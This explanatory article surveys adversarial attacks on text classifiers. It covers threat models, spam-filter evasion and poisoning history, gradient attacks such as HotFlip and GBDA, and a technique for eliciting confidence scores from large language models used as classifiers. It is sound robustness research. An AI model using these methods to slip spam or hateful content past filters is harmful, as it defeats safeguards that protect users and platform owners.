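# Adversarial examples for text classification: white-box and black-box attacks, benchmark datasets and input length

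## Text classifiers and what an adversarial example is

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from legitimate mail, social networks use them to find hateful posts, and businesses use them to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. An adversarial example for a text classifier is a text that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gives it the wrong label, while a human reader would still give it the original label. The change is called a perturbation, and it can affect single characters, words or whole sentences. A procedure for producing adversarial examples is called an attack, and the classifier under attack is called the victim model.

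Spammers have an obvious motive for making such texts, but most published attacks come from researchers, who want to know how far they can trust a classifier's accuracy on ordinary text.

### From text to label

A text classifier assigns a label to a text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers that represents the token. A neural network combines the embeddings into a confidence score for each label. This score is the probability the classifier gives to that label, so the scores add up to 1. The classifier outputs the label with the highest score.

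*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on guaranteeing that small changes to the input don't alter a language model's answer, distinguishes a "soft" classifier, which returns the probability of every label, from a "hard" one, which returns only the top label. An attacker who sees the probabilities can tell when they are getting closer to the point where the label changes, while one who sees only the label learns very little until it changes.

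An invented classifier for restaurant reviews, far simpler than any in use, makes the arithmetic visible. Each word has a single weight in place of an embedding: cold −1.2, rude −1.5, good +1.0, chilly −0.4, curt −0.3, and 0 for every other word. If s is the sum of the weights of all the words in a review, then

P(negative) = 1 / (1 + e^s)

The review "The soup was cold, the waiter was rude, but the dessert was good" has 13 words, and its correct label is negative. Its score is s = −1.2 − 1.5 + 1.0 = −1.7, so P(negative) is 0.85 and the classifier labels it correctly. Ten of the 13 words contribute nothing to s, and word order makes no difference.

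### The four kinds of victim model

Real victim models come in four main kinds. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters along the text, each responding to certain short runs of words, and bases the label on the pooled responses. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the words in order, updating a running summary at each one; the common bidirectional version, or BiLSTM, does this from both ends. BERT and its relatives are transformers, which compute the representation of each token from all the others. Their developers train them on large amounts of plain text, and users then fine-tune them (train them further) on labelled examples. The newest kind is a large language model, which receives an instruction and the text in a prompt and replies with a label.

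*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) calls this last arrangement a zero-shot classifier, because the model needs no training for the particular task. The model replies in ordinary words, which the user's software maps to one of the labels.

Attacks from 2018 to 2024 usually targeted CNNs, LSTMs and BERT-type models, which do well on unaltered text. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) trained a CNN and two BiLSTMs on Yelp reviews of at most 50 tokens, and all three labelled between 94% and 97% of the test reviews correctly. One of the BiLSTMs had an attention layer, which gives some words more influence than others. The researchers found that this layer gave higher weights to words such as "awesome" and "disappointed", which makes the trained network similar to the toy classifier in that respect.

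Researchers disagree about whether large language models are equally sensitive to small changes of wording. Wang and colleagues write that synonym substitution, which replaces words with others of similar meaning, can easily mislead them. But *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that the classic edits to the form of a text, including synonym substitution, barely affect Jev, a recent decision model. The two statements concern different models, so both may be true.

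### From spam filters to images

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the study of adversarial examples to 2004, when researchers began to analyse how spammers disguised their messages. Spammers had learned to misspell words typical of spam and to add words typical of legitimate email. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that the field began in 2014, the date many papers give, when results on image recognition began to attract attention.

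In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each change to a message has a cost, and the adversary makes changes only if getting past the filter is worth more than their total cost. They pointed out that a spammer will not alter an email so much that it stops helping to sell the product. This is an early form of the requirement that an adversarial example stay close to its original.

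The following year Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how well the padding worked. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Each filter was a set of word weights and a threshold, and one was a logistic regression, the same form as the toy classifier. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. Words that are frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. Adding 150 or fewer well-chosen words got half of the blocked spam past either filter. An attacker who could send test messages to the filter needed to add only 30 words.

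The term "adversarial example" came from work on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network mislabel it. For every picture they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a faster method that uses the gradient, which measures how fast the classifier's error changes as each input number changes. The method shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the error. In one demonstration, the shift matched the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and the network still changed its answer.

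Goodfellow and his co-authors also argued that even a plain weighted sum is vulnerable, because many small changes to the input, made in the right directions, add up to a large change in the output. Earlier researchers had attributed the vulnerability to the complicated, non-linear nature of neural networks. The group's example was a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. After they shifted the pixels by 0.25, on a scale from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink), the error rate was 99%, although people can still read such digits easily.

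### Why text is a different problem

Attacks on neural networks for text came a few years later. *Generating Textual Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Models* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) dates the first to 2017 and explains why researchers could not simply reuse the image methods.

Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one very slightly, as they could by brightening a pixel, and there is nothing between "rude" and "curt". An attacker can compute a small change to the embedding of "rude" that would raise the classifier's error, but the resulting list of numbers will usually not be the embedding of any word, so it cannot be written as text.

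Changes to text, such as a substituted word, are also visible, whereas changes to an image can be too small for the eye to detect. The reader normally sees only the altered text, and the attacker has to hope that nothing in it seems odd.

Preserving meaning is the main difficulty with text. An altered image that looks almost the same as the original almost always keeps its correct label, so researchers who secure the first property get the second as well. A text, however, can differ from the original by one word in fifty and mean the opposite. Xu and colleagues observe that slight noise on a photograph of a panda is unlikely to make people see a gibbon, but that adding the word "not" can reverse the sentiment of a sentence.

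### The definition and its four criteria

Let x be the original text, y its correct label and F the victim model, and suppose that the model gets the original right, so that F(x) = y. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example if

F(x′) ≠ y and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

Sim measures how similar the two texts are, and ε is the lowest similarity the researcher will accept. Sim is usually an automatic score of semantic similarity, or closeness in meaning. A separate model turns each text into a single sentence embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues express the same idea as a distance that must stay below ε.

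This definition describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong label t and needs F(x′) = t. When there are only two labels, such as positive and negative for reviews, the two goals are the same.

Other researchers define the permitted edits directly instead of scoring the result. *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on proving that a classifier resists synonym substitution, defines a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours among the embeddings and permits any text made by swapping any of the words for one of their synonyms. If each of the 13 words in the soup review had eight synonyms, every position would have nine options and there would be 9¹³ permitted versions, about 2.5 trillion. An attacker therefore needs a search method, and the available methods depend on how much of the classifier the attacker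 can see.

The search is easy in the toy example. Replacing "cold" with "chilly" and "rude" with "curt" gives "The soup was chilly, the waiter was curt, but the dessert was good".

| Change to the review | s | P(negative) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1.7 | 0.85 | negative |
| cold → chilly | −0.9 | 0.71 | negative |
| rude → curt | −0.5 | 0.62 | negative |
| both | +0.3 | 0.43 | positive |

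The first substitution adds 0.8 to s and the second adds 1.2, and only together do they raise s past 0, where the label changes. Goodfellow and his co-authors described small effects adding up in the same way across pixels, but here there are only two, each from replacing a whole word.

Now suppose the attacker replaces "cold" with "hot" and "rude" with "kind". Both new words have weight 0, so s = 1.0 and P(negative) drops to 0.27. The label flips by a wider margin than it did with the synonyms, and F(x′) ≠ y holds. However, the classifier is correct, because the review is now favourable. The similarity condition should exclude this case but may not, since the two reviews share 11 of their 13 words and describe the same meal.

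For this reason Xu and colleagues list four criteria for a good adversarial example in text:

- it makes the classifier give a wrong label;
- it is similar to the original;
- it is fluent, so that it reads like something a person would write;
- it keeps its original label in the eyes of a human reader.

The fourth criterion is label preservation. Without it, they note, attacking a sentiment classifier would be trivial, because one could replace "amazing" with "awful". They measure the first three criteria automatically and maintain that only people can judge label preservation.

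A change to a text can affect its fluency and its meaning independently. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the sentence "Save me it's over 100°F", taken from work on machine translation. Changing the number to 102 gives a natural sentence with a different meaning. Replacing "over" with "above" keeps both the meaning and the fluency. A version with strings of random letters would make readers suspicious.

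Whether an edit preserves the label can also be unclear, and it often is with synonym substitution. Xu and colleagues mention the change from "good" to "tolerable", where the words are related but the sentiment may have changed. Wang and colleagues illustrate the weakness of large language models by replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" in the sentence "The airline's response to the delayed flights was thoughtful". But "polite" is fainter praise, so a model that becomes less sure the customer was pleased is not obviously wrong. The toy example has the same problem, since "chilly" is milder than "cold" and "curt" is milder than "rude". Most people would presumably still read the review as a complaint, but confirming that would require asking some of them.

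### Poisoning and ordinary errors

So far, the classifier has already been trained, and the attacker changes the text but not the model. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, calls this evasion and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with training, for instance by adding material to the training data.

Spam filters were also an early target of poisoning. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, sent a filter emails that each contained an entire dictionary. Users would correctly mark these emails as spam, and the filter, when next retrained, would learn to associate thousands of ordinary words with spam. About 100 such emails in a training set of 10,000 made the filter block so much legitimate mail that it was useless. A poisoned classifier can misclassify anyone's texts, even if the attacker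 never altered them, whereas evasion affects only the texts that the attacker has rewritten.

Adversarial examples also differ from ordinary errors, because the definition starts from a text that the classifier gets right. The one text in twenty that a classifier with 95% accuracy mislabels is therefore not an adversarial example. Adversarial examples differ from noisy inputs too. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on handwritten digits. The classifier was still right about half the time on digits covered with random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it was never right on digits with a crafted distortion roughly one-sixteenth as strong. Accuracy under random noise is therefore a poor guide to accuracy under attack, and the same caution applies to a text classifier that copes well with accidental typing errors.

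### Measuring an attack

Papers report the strength of an attack in two ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test texts correctly before an attack and 190 after it.

After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, here 190 out of 1,000, or 19%. Attack success rate is the share of initially correctly labelled texts that the attack turned into errors, here (950 − 190) / 950, or 80%. The 50 texts that the classifier mislabelled before the attack lower the accuracy but don't affect the success rate. Sultana and colleagues likewise run the classifier on their sample first and attack only the texts it labels correctly. They record a failure if eight rounds of revision produce no acceptable adversarial example for a text.

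The success rate equals 1 minus the ratio of the accuracy after the attack to the accuracy before it, so a reader who knows the accuracy before the attack can convert one measure into the other. In the example, the success rate is 1 − 19/95, or 80%. If the classifier had started with 800 correct texts and ended with the same 190, the after-attack accuracy would still be 19%, but the success rate would be 76%.

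Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how heavily the attack altered the texts, because an attacker who may rewrite everything can get almost any label. Researchers therefore also report the perturbation rate, which is the share of a text's words that the attack changed (2 out of 13 in the soup review, or 15%), and the average semantic similarity between the original and altered texts. For attacks that work by trial and error, they also count queries. A query is one text submitted to the victim model, and the query budget is the number of queries the attacker may use on each text.

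Lowering the threshold ε admits looser paraphrases, which can raise the success rate but not lower it, so success rates from papers with different thresholds are not directly comparable. Xu and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing methods at roughly equal attack strength. On the Yelp reviews, they tuned each method until the classifier's accuracy fell to about 90%, then 80%, then 70%, and compared the quality of the altered texts at each level. For every method they tested, similarity and fluency got worse as the attacks got stronger.

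## What the attacker can see: white-box, black-box and the cases between

A success rate also depends on what the attacker knew. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can study it directly, while one who can only post comments on a website and see whether they appear has to work by trial and error. Researchers state such assumptions in a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe the attacker's knowledge.

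### Four levels of access

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and can use them to compute gradients. In a score-based (soft-label) black-box attack, the attacker submits texts and sees the model's confidence scores. In a label-only (hard-label or decision-based) black-box attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker gets nothing from the victim model, so they build the altered text against a substitute model and hope the victim makes the same mistake.

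The three attackers learn different amounts about the soup review. The white-box attacker can read the toy classifier's weights, so they know before sending anything that "chilly" and "curt" would add 0.8 and 1.2 to s, and that the two swaps together will change the label. The score-based attacker has to submit a version with each swap. The scores returned are 0.71 for "chilly" and 0.62 for "curt", compared with 0.85 for the original, so both swaps help and "curt" helps more. The label-only attacker who submits the same two versions gets "negative" both times and cannot tell whether either swap helps.

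The transfer attacker has to rely on a substitute model. Suppose the substitute has learned weights of −1.0 for "cold", −1.0 for "rude", +1.2 for "good" and 0 for "curt". Replacing "rude" with "curt" raises the substitute's total from −0.8 to +0.2 and flips its label. The attacker sends that version to the victim model, but the attack fails because s is still −0.5 there.

| Setting | What the attacker sees | Typical method | Realistic case |
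|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | parameters and gradients | use gradients to choose which words to change | the owner has published the classifier |
| Score-based black-box | the confidence scores for each query | keep the changes that lower the correct label's score | a paid sentiment-analysis service |
| Label-only black-box | the predicted label for each query | flip the label with heavy changes, then undo as many as possible | a comment form that accepts or rejects posts |
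| Transfer | nothing | attack a substitute and reuse the result | a spammer who never learns which messages arrived |

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), gives the closest thing to official definitions. It defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

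They divide black-box attacks into score-based and decision-based ones and treat transfer as a further method. In some of the transfer attacks they cite, the attacker queries the victim model and then trains a substitute on its outputs, so the attack is partly score-based. In others, the attacker trains several substitutes without querying the victim. In one of their examples, researchers got past the email filter of the security company Proofpoint by training a model to imitate it and using what they learned against the real filter.

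### Cases that fit the definitions badly

Many companies fine-tune someone else's published model on their own data. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, and 48.1% said they did this. An attacker can download the same starting model and compute its gradients, but they differ from the victim model's because fine-tuning has changed the parameters. This is grey-box access in NIST's sense. The attacker can then fine-tune their own copy on similar texts to get a substitute unusually close to the victim model.

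If a company publishes its fine-tuned classifier, most papers on text would call an attack on it white-box. Under NIST's wording, the attack is grey-box unless the attacker also has the training data, even though an attacker can compute the gradient for a given text without that data.

Papers disagree about whether a service that returns confidence scores gives an attacker black-box or grey-box access. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, describe ParallelDots's sentiment service, which returned scores for "positive", "neutral" and "negative". They call this a black-box setting, as Vassilev and colleagues would. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, call access to such scores a form of grey-box access and use "black-box" only for attackers who see just the prediction. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) also classes the probabilities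 with which a model samples each next token as grey-box information.

In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) review earlier work and place TextFooler, a well-known synonym substitution attack that has access only to confidence scores, under the heading "White-box Attacks". The heading "Black-box Attacks" covers only label-only attacks, although their text describes TextFooler's setting as soft-label black-box. Two papers that both report "black-box" success rates may still have given their attackers very different amounts of information, so it is safer to check what the victim model returned for each query.

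A large language model used as a classifier may return only a one-word label, which gives the attacker label-only access. Formento and colleagues consider this the realistic case because, they say, commercial models return generated text without probabilities. The attacker can still prompt the model to state its confidence. In their method, the attacker first asks for several guesses at the label, then for a rating of each guess on a five-step scale from "Highest" to "Lowest". The attacker converts these ratings to points, from 5 down to 1, and uses each label's share of the total as an estimated confidence score.

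The attacker now has feedback much like that of a score-based attack, without any extra access. Getting this feedback requires control of the instruction as well as the text. A spammer whose message ends up inside someone else's prompt controls only the text, and may not even learn the label.

Some attackers train a separate model, a generator, to write adversarial examples. Xu and colleagues explain that the generator and the victim model usually form one large network during training, and the generator learns from the victim's error. It can then alter new texts without any contact with the victim. They report that researchers generally call such attacks grey-box, although the attacker in effect has white-box access during training and none afterwards. If the victim's owner later retrains the classifier, the generator is still fitted to the old model, so its texts amount to a transfer attack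 on the new one.

"Grey-box" can mean that the attacker has partial knowledge of the system, sees its confidence scores, or has full access that ends before the attack begins, so the term is of little use unless the paper defines it.

### Other ways of sorting attacks

An attacker's access is independent of the attacker's goal. In *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe a targeted attack as raising the score of the chosen wrong label and an untargeted attack as lowering the score of the correct label. Roth and colleagues add that converting one into the other is usually straightforward. Real attackers often care about errors in one direction only. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where the defender may worry only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. A spammer likewise gains nothing when the filter blocks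 a legitimate email.

Attacks also differ in whether they change characters, words or sentences. TextBugger, by Li and colleagues, can change "foolish" to "fo0lish", a character-level change, or to "silly", a word-level change. Sentence-level attacks typically add a whole sentence written by the attacker. TextBugger has a white-box and a black-box version, which make the same kinds of edit but find the important words differently, so you can't tell from the level of the change how much access the attacker needs.

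Most attacks compute a separate perturbation for each text, whereas a universal attack uses a single perturbation that works on most inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers found one for images by optimising a pattern over a sample of pictures. The pattern also worked against networks with other architectures. The equivalent for text would be a fixed phrase that the attacker can add to any text. The lists of innocent words that Lowd and Meek added to spam come close, since one list could serve many messages. A universal perturbation may take a lot of computing to find, but the attacker can then reuse it without further queries.

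Roth and colleagues prefer to sort the components of attacks rather than whole attacks, because they think sorting whole attacks by access, goal and level exaggerates the differences between them. Many attacks differ in only one component, and a trivial change can move an attack from one category to another.

### The four parts of an attack

For this they build on TextAttack, a software library that contains 16 published attacks in a common format. Each attack in the library has four parts:

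- a goal function, which determines whether the attack has succeeded;
- constraints, which determine whether an altered text is acceptable;
- a transformation, which generates possible changes;
- a search method, which decides which changes to try and which to keep.

In the soup example, the goal is any label other than negative, and the transformation replaces a word with a listed synonym. Suppose the only constraint is that at most 20% of the words may change. A greedy search, which always takes the best single step, tries both swaps and keeps "curt", which lowers P(negative) more. It then adds "chilly" and succeeds. With a limit of 10%, the attacker may change only one of the 13 words, and the attack fails, even though the goal, transformation and search are the same.

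TextAttack's descriptions of four published untargeted attacks show how attacks can combine the same components in different ways. TextFooler and a genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues both take replacement words from counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted to place synonyms close together and other related words, such as opposites, further apart. BERT-Attack uses the BERT model to suggest words that fit the context, and HotFlip uses the victim model's gradients.

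| Attack | Transformation | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | nearby words in counter-fitted embeddings | word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | greedy, most important words first |
| Genetic attack | nearby words in counter-fitted embeddings | word similarity, share of words changed, fluency | combines and alters a population of candidates |
| BERT-Attack | words that BERT predicts | sentence similarity, number of words changed | greedy, most important words first |
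| HotFlip | swaps chosen by gradient | word similarity, part of speech, number of words changed | keeps several of the best candidates at each step |

In this scheme, the access an attack needs depends on its parts and has no separate category. HotFlip's transformation requires gradients, while TextFooler's search requires the model's scores to decide which words are important.

The library's documentation advises against comparing these attacks as they stand, because their constraints differ. To test a new search method properly, researchers need to hold the other three parts fixed.

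### Which attacker to assume

Researchers disagree about which setting deserves the most attention. The case for white-box attacks starts from Kerckhoffs's principle, an 1883 rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to classifiers and consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence will stay secret. They allow the defender some secrets, like a cryptographer's keys, provided that the defender can easily replace them after a leak and an attacker cannot work them out from queries. A classifier's parameters meet neither condition well, since retraining takes far longer than changing a password and an attacker with enough queries may be able to train a close copy.

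White-box attacks are also useful to people who are not worried about attackers. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas a deliberate search may find it. A classifier that withstands the best-informed attacker will also withstand less informed ones, but one that withstands less informed attackers will not necessarily withstand the best-informed. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that white-box tests are popular because they allow the strongest attacks and so measure robustness most accurately.

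That reasoning assumes that white-box attacks come close to the worst case, and with text they may not. Schwinn and colleagues point out that gradient methods are less effective when the attacker has to choose among discrete words. Their evidence comes from attempts to make language models produce harmful answers, where people still did better than automatic attacks. Xu and colleagues' results on sentiment classifiers also suggest that white-box attacks may fall short. They compared five such attacks with TextFooler, which was the most consistent at keeping altered texts fluent and similar to the originals. But TextFooler was not the strongest attack everywhere, and on short Yelp reviews it could not push the CNN's accuracy below about 87%.

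A white-box attack can also fail because some defences make the gradients useless to an attacker without making the classifier much harder to fool. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports attacks designed for such defences that circumvented seven of the nine defences one leading conference had accepted that year. Carlini and colleagues recommend adapting the attack to each defence and trying several different kinds. Someone with full access can also run any black-box attack, so a white-box test that uses only gradients is incomplete.

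The opposing view is that few real attackers have such access. Only 4.1% of the respondents to Grosse and colleagues' survey gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires. Without the requirement that outsiders have the model, the figure rises to 34.6%. The team also asked how many queries were possible, and compared the answers with an overview of 11 black-box attacks:

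| Queries possible | Share of respondents | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36.5% | – |
| fewer than 100 | about 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| more than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| unlimited | about 16% | – |

The remaining 19% did not answer. Most of the attacks were designed for a query limit that hardly anyone sets, but an attack that needs 1,000 queries still works where the limit is higher or absent, as it was for about a quarter of respondents. The survey covered AI systems of all kinds, so the shares could be quite different for text classifiers.

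For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then examined phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) that a commercial detector had been uncertain about. Vassilev and colleagues report that Apruzzese's team identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples, and that the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

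Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detection, which is closer to text classification. It has several layers, and the first ones are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. The system does not return its verdict immediately, so a spammer would struggle to collect even the labels that a label-only attack needs.

Query counts are an imperfect measure of the resources an attack requires. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last. Both teams relied on their own expertise. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that estimates of the resources an attack requires should include human effort, which none of the 88 papers they reviewed had measured.

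Work on other kinds of classifier makes similar points. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies network intrusion detection, calls gradient-based attacks a powerful research tool but not a practical threat, because outsiders can neither see nor query the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews well-known "real-world" attacks and argues that existing safeguards outside machine learning could have handled much of the risk.

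Defenders of white-box research can reply that the absence of recorded incidents is weak evidence, since the owner of a classifier may never notice a text that slipped through. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients. The 4.1% in the survey covers access by third parties but not by employees or thieves. Outsiders can also use white-box methods indirectly, by computing gradients on a substitute model and using the resulting text against the target.

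Apruzzese and colleagues reply that attackers choose whichever working method takes the fewest resources, and that most attackers know little about the system. They conclude that a defence that stops only poorly informed attackers is worth having, even if it would fail a white-box test.

Part of the disagreement disappears once the purpose of the test is clear. Carlini and colleagues, who argue for white-box evaluation, accept that studying how to protect one particular spam detector from outsiders would need a very different evaluation from studying worst-case robustness. A classifier claimed to be robust in general should withstand an attacker with full access and every available method. How often attackers will get past a particular service depends more on what that service returns, how many queries it allows and how much effort they are willing to put into getting a text through.

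## White-box attacks that use the classifier's gradients

Gradient attacks on images shift the pixels. An attacker who has a text classifier's parameters can shift the embeddings in the same way, but then has to turn the shifted embeddings back into words.

### Adding noise to the embeddings

The most direct method is to pick the nearest real word after the shift. Let e be the embedding of one word and J the classifier's loss, a measure of error that rises as the confidence score of the correct label falls. The attacker computes

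e′ = e + η · ∂J/∂e

where η sets the size of the step, and replaces the word with whichever word has the embedding closest to e′.

The toy classifier can show the problem if we give each word a second number, which the classifier ignores. "Rude" is then at (−1.5, 2.0), "curt" at (−0.3, 1.6) and "spoon" at (0, 2.1). The attack must raise s to raise the error on the soup review, so it increases the first number of "rude".

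| Shift | New point | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (−1.0, 2.0) | rude |
| 1.0 | (−0.5, 2.0) | curt |
| 1.5 | (0, 2.0) | spoon |

The small shift has no effect, because the nearest word is still the original. The large shift gives "the waiter was spoon". Only a shift of intermediate size gives a useful synonym, and the attacker cannot know the right size in advance. In a real classifier, the gradient points towards higher error whether or not any suitable word lies in that direction. If the attacker shifts every word at once, the resulting text tends to be incoherent. It may not even fool the classifier, because the error was high at e′ and the word the attacker submits lies at a different point.

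### HotFlip: estimating every swap at once

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by considering only swaps between real tokens. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the entry for that token and a 0 in the entry for every other item in the vocabulary. Swapping token a for token b therefore subtracts 1 from a's entry and adds 1 to b's.

The gradient with respect to this list has an entry for every token, including those that are absent from the text. The estimated effect of a swap is the difference between two entries:

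change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

One forward pass (running the classifier on the text) and one backward pass (computing the gradient) give these entries for every position. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols, the attacker can use them to rank all 13,800 possible substitutions. Without the gradient, the attacker would have to run the classifier once for each substitution.

In the toy classifier, the gradient of s with respect to a word's entry is the word's weight. Replacing "rude" with "curt" changes s by −0.3 − (−1.5) = +1.2, and replacing "cold" with "chilly" changes it by −0.4 − (−1.2) = +0.8. Both estimates are exact because s is a plain sum.

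Even here, the loss, −ln P(negative), curves as s rises instead of being a plain sum. The formula predicts that the loss will increase by 0.19 for "curt" and 0.12 for "chilly", while the true increases are 0.31 and 0.17. The ranking is still right, but it may be wrong in a deep network because the gradient gives only the slope at the current text. A swap is a full step from one word to another, and the slope can change along the way and depends on the surrounding words.

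Ebrahimi and colleagues combine several changes using a beam search, which keeps the best few partly altered texts and recomputes the gradient for each after every change. They treat an insertion or deletion as a run of substitutions, since it shifts every later character in the word by one place.

The formula doesn't measure whether a replacement preserves the meaning of the text. Among the toy classifier's weighted words, the best replacement for "rude" is "good". This single change adds 2.5 to s and is enough to change the label, but it also turns the review's criticism of the waiter into praise. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore tested mainly character changes, and allowed a change only if the resulting string was not a word in the vocabulary.

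The victim model took characters as input and sorted the short news items of the AG News dataset into four topics. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the model's label for an item about Soweto from World (57% confidence) to Science/Technology (95% confidence). The attack could change at most 10% of the characters. It succeeded on more than 90% of the texts even when success required the classifier to be 90% confident in the wrong label. When success required only 50% confidence, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.49% on the original texts to 85.71% on the altered ones.

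A model that reads characters computes an embedding for any string, including misspellings, and a single edit can move that embedding far. When "local" was changed to "loral", the nearest neighbours of the new string included "moral" and "coral". Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) similarly found, in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, that changing five characters reduced a character-based CNN's accuracy to that of guessing.

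Swapping whole words was much harder. On film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), Ebrahimi's team required the old and new words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and did not replace function words. With one or two swaps, they produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences that the classifier had labeled correctly. Some of these replaced a mildly positive word in a negative review with a stronger one, such as "good" with "terrific".

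The team also used HotFlip for adversarial training, which adds attacked texts to the training data. The attack's success rate on the character model fell from 98.16% to 69.32%, and the error rate on ordinary texts also fell slightly. Training on noise in the embeddings instead of altered texts lowered the success rate only to 87.43%, so making a model resistant to shifted embeddings evidently gives it limited protection against actual misspellings.

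### GBDA: searching over probabilities

HotFlip chooses one change at a time, so it can miss changes that fool the classifier only in combination. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack), which optimises all positions together. It gives each position a probability for every token in the vocabulary and adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent.

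The classifier can process such a mixture because it first looks up embeddings, which can be averaged. If a position in the toy review is 70% "rude" and 30% "curt", its weight is 0.7 × (−1.5) + 0.3 × (−0.3) = −1.14. Moving probability from "rude" to "curt" raises that weight smoothly, so the attacker can follow the gradient.

A mixture is not a text, however, and a classifier may respond to the average of two words quite differently from either one. The attacker needs probabilities that still work after drawing a single token from them. GBDA deals with this by using the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth imitation of a random draw. Each token j at a position has an adjustable number θ_j, and the method adds random noise g_j to it:

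p_j = exp((θ_j + g_j)/T) / Σ_v exp((θ_v + g_v)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. When the noise g_j comes from the Gumbel distribution, picking the token with the largest θ_j + g_j is equivalent to sampling from the underlying probabilities. The formula replaces this abrupt choice with a smooth one. At a low temperature T, nearly all the weight falls on one token, and the weight spreads out as T rises.

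The search starts close to the original text because θ is initially 12 or 15 for the original token and 0 for every other token. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the original token starts with a probability of about 0.84 or 0.99, respectively.

GBDA then minimises a sum of three terms. The adversarial term falls as the score of the best wrong label rises relative to that of the correct label, and reaches zero once the wrong label leads by a set amount. The fluency term is higher when the text is less probable under a separate language model. The similarity term uses BERTScore, which matches each token to the one in the other text with the most similar contextual embedding. After 100 rounds of optimisation, the attacker samples up to 100 texts and stops at the first one the classifier mislabels.

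Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table gives accuracy (%) before and after the attack for BERT and two other transformers.

| Victim model | Yelp | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.8 → 2.9 | 93.8 → 7.6 | 94.8 → 6.6 |
| XLM | 96.3 → 3.4 | 87.6 → 0.1 | 94.4 → 5.4 |
| BERT | 97.3 → 4.7 | 93.0 → 3.0 | 95.1 → 2.5 |

These figures correspond to success rates of 95% to 97% for BERT. The average semantic similarity was 0.92 on Yelp and IMDB and 0.82 on AG News.

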